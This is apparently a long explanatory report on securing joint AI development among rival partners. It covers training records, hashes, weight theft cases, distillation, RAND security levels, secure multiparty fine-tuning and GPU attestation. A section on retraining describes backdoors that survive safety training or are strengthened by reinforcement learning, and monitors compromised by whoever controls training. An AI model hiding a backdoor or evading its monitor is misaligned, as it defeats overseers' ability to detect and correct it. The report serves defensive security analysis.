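To investigate a suspicious model, the partners would need records of how they made it. *AI Integrity* recommends recording the source of each piece of data, every change made to it, and the random numbers used, and keeping signed copies of the model from different stages. The records should identify which model wrote any AI-generated text, because a compromised model could pass on its behaviour through that text. Most of these records would expose something a partner would prefer to keep private.

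| Record | Who would have to show it | What it could reveal about tampering | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, with sources and changes | Data owner | Poisoned examples | The data itself |
| Post-training examples and scoring rules | Developer | Examples that favour one actor | Much of the developer's know-how |
| Random numbers and the order of the data | Host and developer | Rigged starting numbers, or undeclared data | Little on its own |
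| Copies of the model during training | Host | Altered or swapped weights | The weights |
| Approvals and code changes | All partners | Changes that nobody authorised | Parts of the training method |

To check copies of the model, the partners could exchange hashes instead of weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. If all partners hold the hash of the model they approved, they can later check that the host is running that model. A matching hash doesn't show that the model was clean when they approved it. Hashes are also less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with.

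Keeping a complete record of training would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the other numbers that training uses. Saving the model only occasionally, along with the data order and random numbers, would cost less and still let another partner recompute selected steps.

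### Retraining a private copy

A partner that distrusts the shared model might train a copy of it further on its own clean data. This would probably remove an obvious bias, and the 250-document study suggests that it might gradually weaken a simple backdoor. But it isn't dependable. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training against bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoors based on digital signatures can persist through further training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can even strengthen a backdoor that was previously too weak to detect. The same problems would affect separate American and Chinese versions of one base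 model.

Retraining from random weights would be much more reliable. It would remove anything the host had done to the old weights, and the partner could choose its own random numbers. But it would not help if the partner reused poisoned data, and it would cost about as much as the original training run, a cost the partners had joined forces to share.

A partner could also use the shared model cautiously and have another AI monitor its answers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training system could compromise the monitor too, so the monitor should come from an independent source.

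Monitoring can work while the weights stay secured in one place, but a partner needs the weights to retrain a private copy. A project that offers retraining as protection against covert steering therefore has to give every partner the file it most wants to protect from theft.

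## Theft and copying by partners

A partner in a joint AI project might be able to steal files without breaking in, because the other partners would already have given its staff passes, passwords and a reason to open the files. The closest public cases are therefore those in which companies accuse their own employees of theft.

### The Google files

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The charges did not concern the weights of any model.

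Ding worked on that software, so Google had authorised him to read about it. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out the timeline. Ding began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had copied more than 1,000 by 2 May 2023. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a second start-up, which planned to build software for running AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either start-up.

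In December 2023 Google caught a later batch of uploads within a week. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies. He did not mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, The Wire China reports, security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, and only then searched his old activity logs and found the earlier files, about 19 months after the first upload.

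Google already logged transfers out of its network, used software and human analysts to look for suspicious behaviour, and restricted the most sensitive files to people who needed them for their work. The evidence was in the logs, but nobody recognised it until the tip gave them a reason to look. A joint project could keep equally good logs and miss a theft in the same way. It would also have to decide who may read the logs, since they would show what every partner's staff were working on.

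In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's seven convictions for stealing trade secrets but threw out seven more for economic espionage, which required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Chhabria found no evidence connecting Ding's Chinese colleagues with the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities (IANS's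 *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)).

Partners in a joint project could face the same problem of proof. They might be able to prove that an engineer on loan from another state had copied files, but not that the engineer's government had asked for them. Expelling that state would be hard to justify on such evidence.

### Limiting what leaves the building

Model weights are a more valuable target than chip designs, because a thief can use them without repeating the training. RAND (2024) reported that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. The developers were Meta and the French company Mistral.

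The defenders' main advantage is that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Suppose that a model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and that the data centre has a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Sending the whole model out would take:

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

If the site lets only one gigabyte leave each day, stealing the same terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would take nearly three years. The model would be well out of date by then, and the thief would have to avoid notice the whole time. A compressed, less accurate copy would take less time to steal, but probably still several months at least.

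A cap like this could be a very good defence against a visiting developer or data owner. It does little against the host, which owns the cables and the equipment that counts the traffic. The host could raise the limit, lay another cable or carry out the storage drives. It might not need to take the weights off site, because it could run a second copy on other chips there. The other partners could install their own meters and guards, but if the host is a state, its police can remove both. To stop the host, the partners would have to keep the weights unreadable on the host's machines, for example with enclaves.

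The cap also limits use of the model. If an average answer is 4 kilobytes, or roughly 700 words, one gigabyte a day is enough for 250,000 answers. That might suit a research group, but it is far too little for a service with millions of users. A project could keep the strict limit at the site where it trains the model and allow more traffic at a second site that serves the public, but the second site would also need the weights.

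### Copying by asking questions

Even under the strict cap, a partner could collect 250,000 answers a day for distillation, and a system that scans for large files leaving the building wouldn't detect this.

American companies have complained for some time that Chinese competitors copy their models. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model to build R1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). In 2026 the State Department made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in a cable warning other countries, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. US intelligence and law enforcement officials also issued a joint statement that year against six Chinese entities, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX among the targets and thought the Chinese government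 was probably aware of the copying, according to IIPLA's *U.S. Officials Accuse Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft*.

China rejects the accusations. A government spokesperson told the United States to "stop smearing Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions" (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*).

Outsiders will find this dispute hard to settle. A developer can examine the questions a customer sent, but it can't see what the customer did with the answers. A resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation, because the public internet is now full of AI-written text that any developer may have trained on. Even where distillation did happen, outsiders would need access to the company's training records to determine how much of the new model's ability came from it and how much came from the company's own work.

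Distillation would be even harder to police in a joint project, because its members are supposed to use the model heavily. A ministry that sends a million questions a day may be running a taxpayer helpline or collecting training data. Reading the questions might show which, but they could contain taxpayers' private details or state secrets. A daily limit for each partner would slow distillation, but it would also penalise the partner that had found the most good uses for the model.

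Querying a model can sometimes reveal parts of its weights as well. Researchers have extracted pieces of an OpenAI model using only its public interface, according to AI Frontiers. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that cryptographers know a key can be used to sign or decrypt 100 million times without anyone working out what it is. They have tested such systems for decades, but nobody has a reliable way to ensure that an AI model put online won't reveal its weights.

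### What researchers carry in their heads

A partner's most portable asset is its know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, call the relevant part of it algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years contain three such periods, so if that rate held, a developer with two years' worth of new methods would need only this fraction of the original computing:

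(1/2)³ = 1/8

That would greatly help a state with few chips, and an engineer might be able to explain some of the methods in a single conversation.

Insights are harder to guard than weights, partly because they contain so little data. A cap on outgoing traffic can make a terabyte take years to leave, but it would not noticeably delay a paragraph. Insights also exist in many places at once, including code, documents, messages and people's memories. Most people in a laboratory can use a model without reading its weights, but they have to know a training method to use it. Nevo's colleagues at RAND therefore expect strict protection of insights to disrupt daily work more than strict protection of weights would.

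Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights could leak. The experts they consulted thought spying through people, and other routes that don't involve hacking, were highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Many leaks happen without a spy, when employees reveal information in conference talks or casual conversation.

An unresolved case at OpenAI shows why companies worry about eavesdropping. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept spoken communications. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

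Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Later that month a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). So the case is not evidence that anyone stole an algorithm. But someone listening to an executive meeting could learn a company's research plans without opening a file, and the usual checks on file transfers would not detect this.

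Partners can also lose know-how when employees change jobs. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its business partner, over trade secrets. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) lists some of Apple's allegations. Whatever the court decides, engineers will still know what they learned at Apple.

### RAND's five levels

RAND rates the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5 by the attackers it should withstand. Level 1 should stop hobbyists and untargeted attacks. Level 5 should stop the most capable spy agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on an operation and spend years on it. They might recruit staff, tamper with hardware and try to break in, all at once.

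Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a second set of five levels for insights, so a company can choose, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The measures for protecting insights would create new problems in a joint project.

| Level for insights | Main measures | Problem for partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Agreeing on a common standard |
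| 3 | Formal classification of secrets, separate networks, checks on suppliers, programmes to catch disloyal staff | Who watches another partner's employees? |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication | Will each government accept the others' vetting? |

Vetting is difficult even within one country. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and says a secret American project probably could not clear many of the people it wanted. Nevo thinks the strictest rules on model weights could apply to small groups, because most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the weights.

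There is little public evidence about which level AI companies had reached by 2026. Without inspecting any company, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cautiously estimate that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures for the lower levels, and that companies could probably begin on level 3 today. They think levels 4 and 5 might need government help.

Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, since those details would help an attacker. But partners can't safely share weights without knowing how well the others would protect them. If one partner reaches level 4 and another only level 2, a thief will target the second. An outside inspector trusted by all the partners could check each site and report only its level.

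### Insiders by agreement

Many of Google's safeguards depended on Ding having one employer. His contract banned outside work that conflicted with Google's business, but an engineer on loan to a joint laboratory would have two employers. Google limits network access for staff who travel to China, but a joint laboratory could hardly do the same to a Chinese partner's staff. When Google became suspicious of Ding, it suspended his access and locked his laptop remotely. In a joint project, the laptop might contain another government's secrets, and that government might treat locking it as a breach of the agreement.

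After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. A joint project could adapt this rule by choosing the two from different partners, so that a thief would need help from the other side. That would make it harder to copy a protected file, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from describing a method to colleagues at home, or a partner from reconstructing secrets from intermediate results it was entitled to see.

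The partners would also need to agree on what counts as theft. Goldstein and Salib count some leaks between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit. A company that had lent its best engineers might disagree, especially if a competitor's product later used methods those engineers had explained.

RAND's main recommendation for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, information and computer systems so that few people know everything. This fits badly with a project meant to combine knowledge. It also makes covert steering harder to find, because a reviewer who sees only one part of the training process may miss a change whose effect depends on another part.

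A partner could avoid some of these problems by keeping its best methods to itself and supplying only what they produce, such as finished training examples. Its methods would be much safer, but the other partners would have to train on those examples without knowing how it made them or why it chose them.

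## Fine-tuning a model without revealing data or weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) could let a data owner and an AI developer do this together without the developer seeing the data or the data owner seeing the model's weights. Each partner's computer works on numbers that look random, and only the agreed result appears in readable form. But MPC is very slow, and nobody has published a demonstration on a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

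In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with all of the backpropagation inside MPC. Backpropagation is the part of training that works backwards through a network to find how each weight should change. VeilTune takes hours to train on a few dozen examples because of how two partners calculate with a number that neither of them knows.

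### Adding hidden numbers

Suppose the data owner wants to use the number 37 in a joint calculation without revealing it. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and keeps it. It then sends the developer 75. Both partners count modulo 100, which means that they keep only the last two digits of any total:

62 + 75 = 137 → 37

Neither party can learn anything about the secret from its own share. The developer sees 75, but the secret could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the other share. Real systems use much larger numbers, and VeilTune works modulo 2⁶⁴. Recovering the secret takes every share, unlike the scheme for splitting a key among nine governments, where any six pieces are enough.

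The partners can add hidden numbers without communicating. Suppose they also hold 15 and 5 as shares of 20. The data owner adds its two shares (62 + 15 = 77), and the developer does the same (75 + 5 = 80). The new shares add up to 157, or 57 when only the last two digits are kept, which is the sum of the hidden numbers 37 and 20. Multiplying a hidden number by one that both partners know also needs no communication, because each partner can multiply its own share.

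A partner that holds both shares can add them together and read everything. A joint project therefore couldn't run both sides of the calculation in the host's data centre. It would need at least two sites under separate control, with a fast connection between them.

### Multiplying hidden numbers

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the answer depends on products of one partner's shares with the other's. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple made up of two random numbers and their product. Somebody creates the triple before the calculation starts and gives each partner a share of all three numbers.

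Suppose that the partners want to multiply 3 by 4, and that their triple is 5, 6 and 30. Their shares might look like this, again modulo 100:

| | Data owner's share | Developer's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden number, *x* | 41 | 62 | 3 |
| Second hidden number, *y* | 90 | 14 | 4 |
| First random number, *a* | 77 | 28 | 5 |
| Second random number, *b* | 19 | 87 | 6 |
| Their product, *ab* | 55 | 75 | 30 |
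| *x* − *a*, which the partners open | 64 | 34 | 98 |
| *y* − *b*, which the partners open | 71 | 27 | 98 |
| Answer, *xy* | 67 | 45 | 12 |

To open a number, the partners show each other their shares of it. They open only the two differences, 3 − 5 and 4 − 6. Both are −2, which is the same as 98 modulo 100. They can then use a formula that Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*:

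*xy* = *ab* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*)

30 + (−2 × 6) + (−2 × 5) + (−2 × −2) = 12

Both partners know the differences by now, so each can work out its share of the answer alone. (Only one of them adds the last term.)

Neither partner can tell from the 98 that the hidden number was 3, because the 5 was random and neither of them knew it. A random 52 was just as likely, and would have given 98 if the hidden number had been 50. But the partners must never use a triple twice. If they hid a 9 with the same 5, they would open a 4, and by comparing it with the 98 they could work out that the new number was 6 larger than the old one.

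### Why softmax costs so much

A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, which MPC handles fairly well. The partners can also send thousands of openings in one message. But between the multiplications, the network applies other functions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities:

softmax(*z*ᵢ) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

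MPC cannot directly calculate an exponential or a division, so the partners must build both out of many multiplications. VeilTune calculates an exponential by dividing the score by 128, putting the result through a polynomial that is accurate for small numbers, and squaring the answer seven times to undo the division.

Softmax also requires finding the largest score in each list, which means comparing hidden numbers. Neither partner can tell from its own shares which of two numbers is larger, so they have to convert the shares into separate binary digits and work through a logic circuit together. A full comparison takes 432 bytes of traffic per partner, and a training step needs a vast number of comparisons. For softmax, VeilTune cuts the traffic to 88 bytes per comparison by using rough versions of the scores, since picking a score very close to the largest does no harm.

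Without MPC, most of the work in a training step is multiplying large tables of numbers. When Xie and colleagues built a training step from standard MPC components, those multiplications accounted for only 9% of the traffic. The functions softmax, GELU and LayerNorm accounted for nearly all the rest.

### One training step in VeilTune

In VeilTune, a data owner holds labelled examples and a developer holds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model for a particular task. The existing model, RoBERTa-large, is public, and training does not change any of its about 355 million weights.

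The adapter uses a popular method called LoRA. Where a layer would normally multiply its input *h* by a table of weights *W*, the adapter adds a correction made from two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*:

*hW* + *hAB*

RoBERTa-large describes each token with 1,024 numbers. VeilTune's tables are 4 numbers wide, and it puts a pair of them in two places in each of the model's last eight layers, so the adapter has this many weights:

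2 × 1,024 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 131,072

A training step then works as follows:

1. The data owner runs a batch of 32 examples through the model's earlier layers on its own computer. Those layers are public and have no adapter, so this needs no cryptography.
2. It splits the results and the correct labels into shares and sends the developer one share of each. The developer has already split the adapter in the same way.
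3. The partners run the last eight layers together on the shares. Each ends up with a share of the model's score for every possible label.
4. They work backwards from the errors to find how each adapter weight should change. This adds only about a seventh to the traffic, because the partners saved the expensive results in the previous step.
5. They update the adapter, which stays split between them for the next step.

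After the last step, the data owner sends its shares of the adapter to the developer and receives nothing back. The developer adds these shares to its own to get the finished weights.

MPC sometimes produces badly wrong results. VeilTune stores fractions as large whole numbers, which grow with each multiplication, so each partner has to shorten its own share afterwards. Very occasionally, the two shortened shares no longer combine correctly, and the result is far from the right value. Every step involves millions of values, so many steps contain at least one such failure.

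The failures are easy to recognise, because they typically produce adjustments of around ten million where normal ones are about one or less. The partners therefore calculate a secret number *s*, which is 1 if every adjustment is reasonable and 0 if any is not, and apply it to each weight:

new weight = old weight + *s* × (proposed weight − old weight)

A bad step leaves the model unchanged, and neither partner learns that the step was bad. VeilTune discarded about 10% of its steps on the task with the shortest texts and half on the task with the longest, with surprisingly little damage. When Xie and colleagues kept the bad steps in one run, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

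### Accuracy, hours and terabytes

Xie and colleagues tested VeilTune on four tasks and two networks, with only 16 training examples per label. Each partner had one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The faster network carried 3 gigabits a second, as within one building, and the slower one carried 200 megabits a second with a longer delay, as between distant sites.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune | Hours, fast network | Hours, slow network | Terabytes per partner |
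|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 | 27.7 | 3.9 |
| Is a Yelp review positive? | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 | 126.2 | 20.5 |
| What is a news story about? (AG News) | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 | 68.1 | 10.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 | 68.4 | 11.4 |

The loss of accuracy is small enough that most users would accept it. The slow-network column would matter more to partners in different countries. On that network, fine-tuning a model to sort Yelp reviews took more than five days. The times exclude the preparation of the triples, which adds about a quarter to the traffic.

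On the film reviews, VeilTune was 3.5 times faster than the best earlier protocol, SecP-Tuning, and 26 times faster than training all of the model's weights in MPC. These speedups are approximate because the figures for both alternatives come from other researchers' hardware. VeilTune was 5.3 percentage points more accurate than SecP-Tuning on average, although SecP-Tuning did slightly better on the film reviews.

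How far is this from pre-training? The film-review run had 150 steps of 32 examples, with about 17 tokens in each:

150 × 32 × 17 = 81,600 tokens

That is about 9 tokens a second, with 48 megabytes of traffic per token. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens. At the same rate, one trillion would take about 3,500 years and require 48 million terabytes of traffic. More computers would shorten the time but wouldn't reduce the traffic. These figures are for training only an adapter for a small model.

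VeilTune therefore suits small post-training jobs on sensitive data, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records. Even for these jobs, it assumes that the main model is public. If the developer also wanted to hide that model's weights, the data owner could no longer run the early layers alone, and multiplying by those weights would require triples and network traffic.

### Copying a hidden adapter

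Earlier protocols avoided some of this overhead by showing the data owner certain intermediate results at every step, such as the model's scores for its examples. These protocols kept the adapter itself hidden, but Xie and colleagues found that the data owner could use the results to build a close copy of it, even while following every rule of the protocol. This works much like distillation, because each result is in effect the response to a query about the adapter.

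On the film reviews, one batch of 32 examples was enough to make a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs, though a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed on 90.6%. The difference was clearer on the hardest task, where the copy agreed with the original 93.0% of the time, against 72.4% for the data owner's own model. Both copies were made under a protocol that reveals the model's internal description of each example. Protocols that reveal only scores leaked less, but still enough to make a usable copy.

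The earlier protocols' security proofs allowed for these disclosures, so none of this contradicts them. A partner considering an MPC protocol should therefore read the list of what it reveals as carefully as the proof. VeilTune reveals only the public model and training settings, the length of each example, and the position of the blank that the model has to fill in.

The finished adapter could still leak information about the data owner's examples, and VeilTune isn't designed to prevent that. It also doesn't protect the adapter from distillation once the developer starts using it.

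### Running a model in secret

Researchers have worked for longer on private inference, using a finished model without revealing the question, the weights or both. It is easier than training because there is no backward pass and errors don't build up from step to step. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2023, PUMA became the first system to handle a model with 7 billion parameters. It split the calculation among three parties and took about five minutes to produce one token.

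Newer systems are much faster, at least by the clock. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, processed 64 tokens with a model of the same size in 8.9 seconds. Their system moves much of the work into one-time keys, which a dealer creates before the question arrives. It needed 134 gigabytes of them for that single pass. Sending that much over a connection of 9.4 gigabits a second would take nearly two minutes:

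134 × 8 / 9.4 ≈ 114 seconds

FuseFSS also assumes by default that the weights are public, but a developer in a joint project would usually want to hide them. So the progress is real but smaller than the drop from five minutes to nine seconds implies.

Such mismatches are normal in this field. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compared 62 systems published since 2022. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had results measured under matching conditions, and that was because one team had rebuilt the other's system.

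### The distance to frontier models

By Das and colleagues' count, the largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. That record has not grown since. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation. Commercial models have passed a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times the 13-billion record.

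Das and colleagues also estimated the resources existing methods would need for larger models. SIGMA, the record holder, uses one-time keys, as FuseFSS does. BumbleBee and NEXUS rely partly or wholly on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers it can't decrypt.

| System | Time per token, measured on 7 to 13 billion parameters | Estimate for 70 billion | Estimate for 405 billion |
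|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparing or delivering keys | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | 164 seconds, after the first token | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one question at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An ordinary computer with several AI chips takes tens of milliseconds per token to run a model with 70 billion parameters. At PUMA's estimated rate, a 500-word answer of about 700 tokens would take nearly two weeks. SIGMA appears far faster, but a model of that size would require 1.4 terabytes of keys, and the roughly 20 minutes needed to deliver them would offset much of its speed advantage.

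These estimates are extrapolated from much smaller models, and a better method could overturn them. The order of magnitude stayed the same, though, when Das and colleagues varied their assumptions. Partners who can't wait might use enclaves instead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which enclaves add less than 7% overhead, but the partners would have to trust the chip's maker.

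### The dealer and the cheats

VeilTune's guarantee holds if both partners are semi-honest and an independent dealer supplies the triples. The dealer must be independent because the triples hide everything else. In the multiplication of 3 by 4, the developer saw the number 98. If the dealer had told the developer that the random number was 5, it could have added 5 to 98 to get 103 and read off the 3.

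Rival states might struggle to agree on a dealer, although a dealer requires less trust than the incorruptible referee would. It only has to produce random numbers and never needs to see the data or the weights, but it must not secretly work with either side. The partners can also generate triples together without a dealer, using further cryptography, but this takes considerably more computing.

Assuming semi-honest partners is riskier. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) showed that a partner who deviates from a protocol that relies on this assumption can corrupt the model or expose the others' training data with almost no risk of detection. This undermines the usual argument for these faster protocols, that fear of getting caught will keep partners honest.

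Stronger protocols can catch a malicious partner. Many attach a tag to every hidden number, equal to the number multiplied by a secret key. The partners hold the tag and the key only as shares, so none of them knows the key. To add 1 to a hidden number and keep its tag valid, a cheating partner would have to add the unknown key to the tag. The others find the mismatch when they check the tags, and they stop the run. A cheating partner can therefore still end the run, but it can't change the result without being detected.

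The extra time and traffic needed to guard against cheating depend on how many partners might cheat. In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues built a three-party system that needs no dealer and tolerates one malicious party. On BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, protection against that party raised the time for 128 tokens from 20 to 59 seconds and the traffic from 1.15 to 4.6 gigabytes, not counting the preparation, which also grew. In the project with a host, a data owner and a developer, this protection would stop any one of them from cheating alone, but not two working together.

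Protocols that protect against a dishonest majority are less efficient than those with weaker assumptions. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the gap at about a factor of ten. Two partners cannot rely on an honest majority, because a single cheat is half of the group.

The gap may be narrowing. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) protects two-party inference against a malicious partner. It runs 1.5 to 2.7 times faster than Shark, the previous year's leading system, and needs two-thirds less communication on BERT-base.

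Das and colleagues found only four systems designed for malicious partners, against 55 for semi-honest ones. All of these systems run models that are already trained. If protection against malicious partners slowed VeilTune's training by the same factors of three to ten, the film-review run would take between 7.5 and 25 hours on the fast network. This is a rough guess, because training uses operations that inference doesn't.

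### Poison that nobody can read

Like an incorruptible referee, MPC cannot keep a participant from supplying poisoned data. Even protocols that detect every departure from the agreed computation have this limit, because the tags on poisoned inputs still match. *Helen* (2019), which describes a system for competitors to train simple models together, acknowledges it.

MPC may even make poisoning harder to find. VeilTune's developer can't read the training data, so it can only test the finished adapter.

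*Helen* suggests checking before training that every input lies within a sensible range. This might catch an impossible blood pressure in a hospital's records, but it could miss a poisoned sentence made entirely of ordinary words. Partners could also run an AI filter on the hidden text. At Cheng and colleagues' unprotected speed of 20 seconds for 128 tokens, a small filter would take under six hours to check a thousand short examples, and about 230 days to check a million.

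Another suggestion is to retrain the model several times, leaving out one partner's data each time, and compare the results. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes this for Cerebro, a system for joint training. The method multiplies an already large amount of computation, since three partners would need three extra training runs. It also tends to miss data that has little effect on ordinary performance, such as data that plants a well-made backdoor.

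Cerebro's second defence is an audit if the model misbehaves after training. Before training, each partner publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data, which, like a hash, fixes the data without revealing it. In an audit, the partners must submit the same data again, and the commitments prevent anyone from substituting a clean set. But a guilty partner can claim to have lost its data, and the others can't recover it from the protocol. An agreement could treat missing data as a breach, though this might punish an honest partner whose storage had failed.

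*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses commitments to link training, use and auditing, so that an auditor can check that it is examining the same data and model that the partners used. The audit also runs inside MPC, which keeps the data hidden from the auditor. *UTrace* (2024) is a method for identifying whose data caused a model's bad behaviour. Both approaches need somebody to suspect the model first.

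Checks on hidden data can also introduce flaws. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found weaknesses in a scheme that screened encrypted contributions for poisoning.

*SafeNet* (2022) tries to limit the damage from poisoned data without identifying it, by combining several models inside MPC instead of training one on everybody's data. If a separate model is trained on each of three partners' data and the three models vote, one poisoned model can't outvote two clean ones. *SafeNet* proves a version of this guarantee and tests it on five datasets with small models. The partners lose some of the benefit of pooling, because no single model learns from all the data. Voting also works much better for classifying loan applications than for writing reports, since two models will rarely produce the same paragraph.

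## AI chips that attest to what they run

Partners who find MPC too slow could train inside enclaves instead. Data and weights reach the machine encrypted, and a chip decrypts them and computes on the unencrypted values at close to normal speed. Secrecy depends on the chip, so each partner needs a way to check remotely that the chip is genuine and is running the agreed software.

Nvidia brought this to AI chips in 2023 with the H100, and calls it confidential computing. The GPU needs a server processor from Intel or AMD to run a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The GPU blocks outside access to most of its memory (90%, for example). Data moving between the virtual machine and the GPU passes in encrypted form through a shared area that the host can read.

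### From a key in the chip to a remote check

Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the system together from patents, talks and their own experiments. In the three-partner project, the data owner could check the host's machine before sending it any hospital records. The check would work roughly like this:

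1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU. Every GPU has a different one, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can recognise the GPU as genuine.
2. When the GPU starts, it loads firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) only if Nvidia has signed it. It then calculates hashes of the firmware and of important security settings.
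3. The data owner sends a random number. The GPU combines this with the hashes and signs the result, using a key that it derives from the one in step 1.
4. The Intel or AMD processor signs a similar statement about the software that the virtual machine loaded, which should include the training program.
5. The data owner checks the signatures and asks the makers whether they have revoked any certificates. It compares the GPU's hashes with Nvidia's published list, and the program's hash with the one that the partners agreed.
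6. If everything matches, the data owner sends the key that decrypts the records.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* expresses the signed statement as a formula:

*σ* = Signₛₖ(Hash(software), *r*)

Here *sk* is the secret key and *r* is the random number. Without *r*, the host could save an old statement, change the software, and send the old statement to anyone who asked. Anybody can check *σ* with the public key. Producing *σ* requires *sk*, so the method fails if *sk* ever leaves the chip.

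Before the run, the partners can all read the training program and calculate its hash for themselves. Harack and colleagues point out that each partner could also keep some of its code hidden and let the others run tests on it inside the enclave. The developer might do this to protect its methods.

### What a valid statement proves

As long as the keys are safe, a valid attestation proves that a genuine chip had loaded software with a certain hash, but partners will want to know much more.

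| Question | Does a valid statement answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with its protections switched on? | Yes |
| Did the machine load the agreed software? | Yes |
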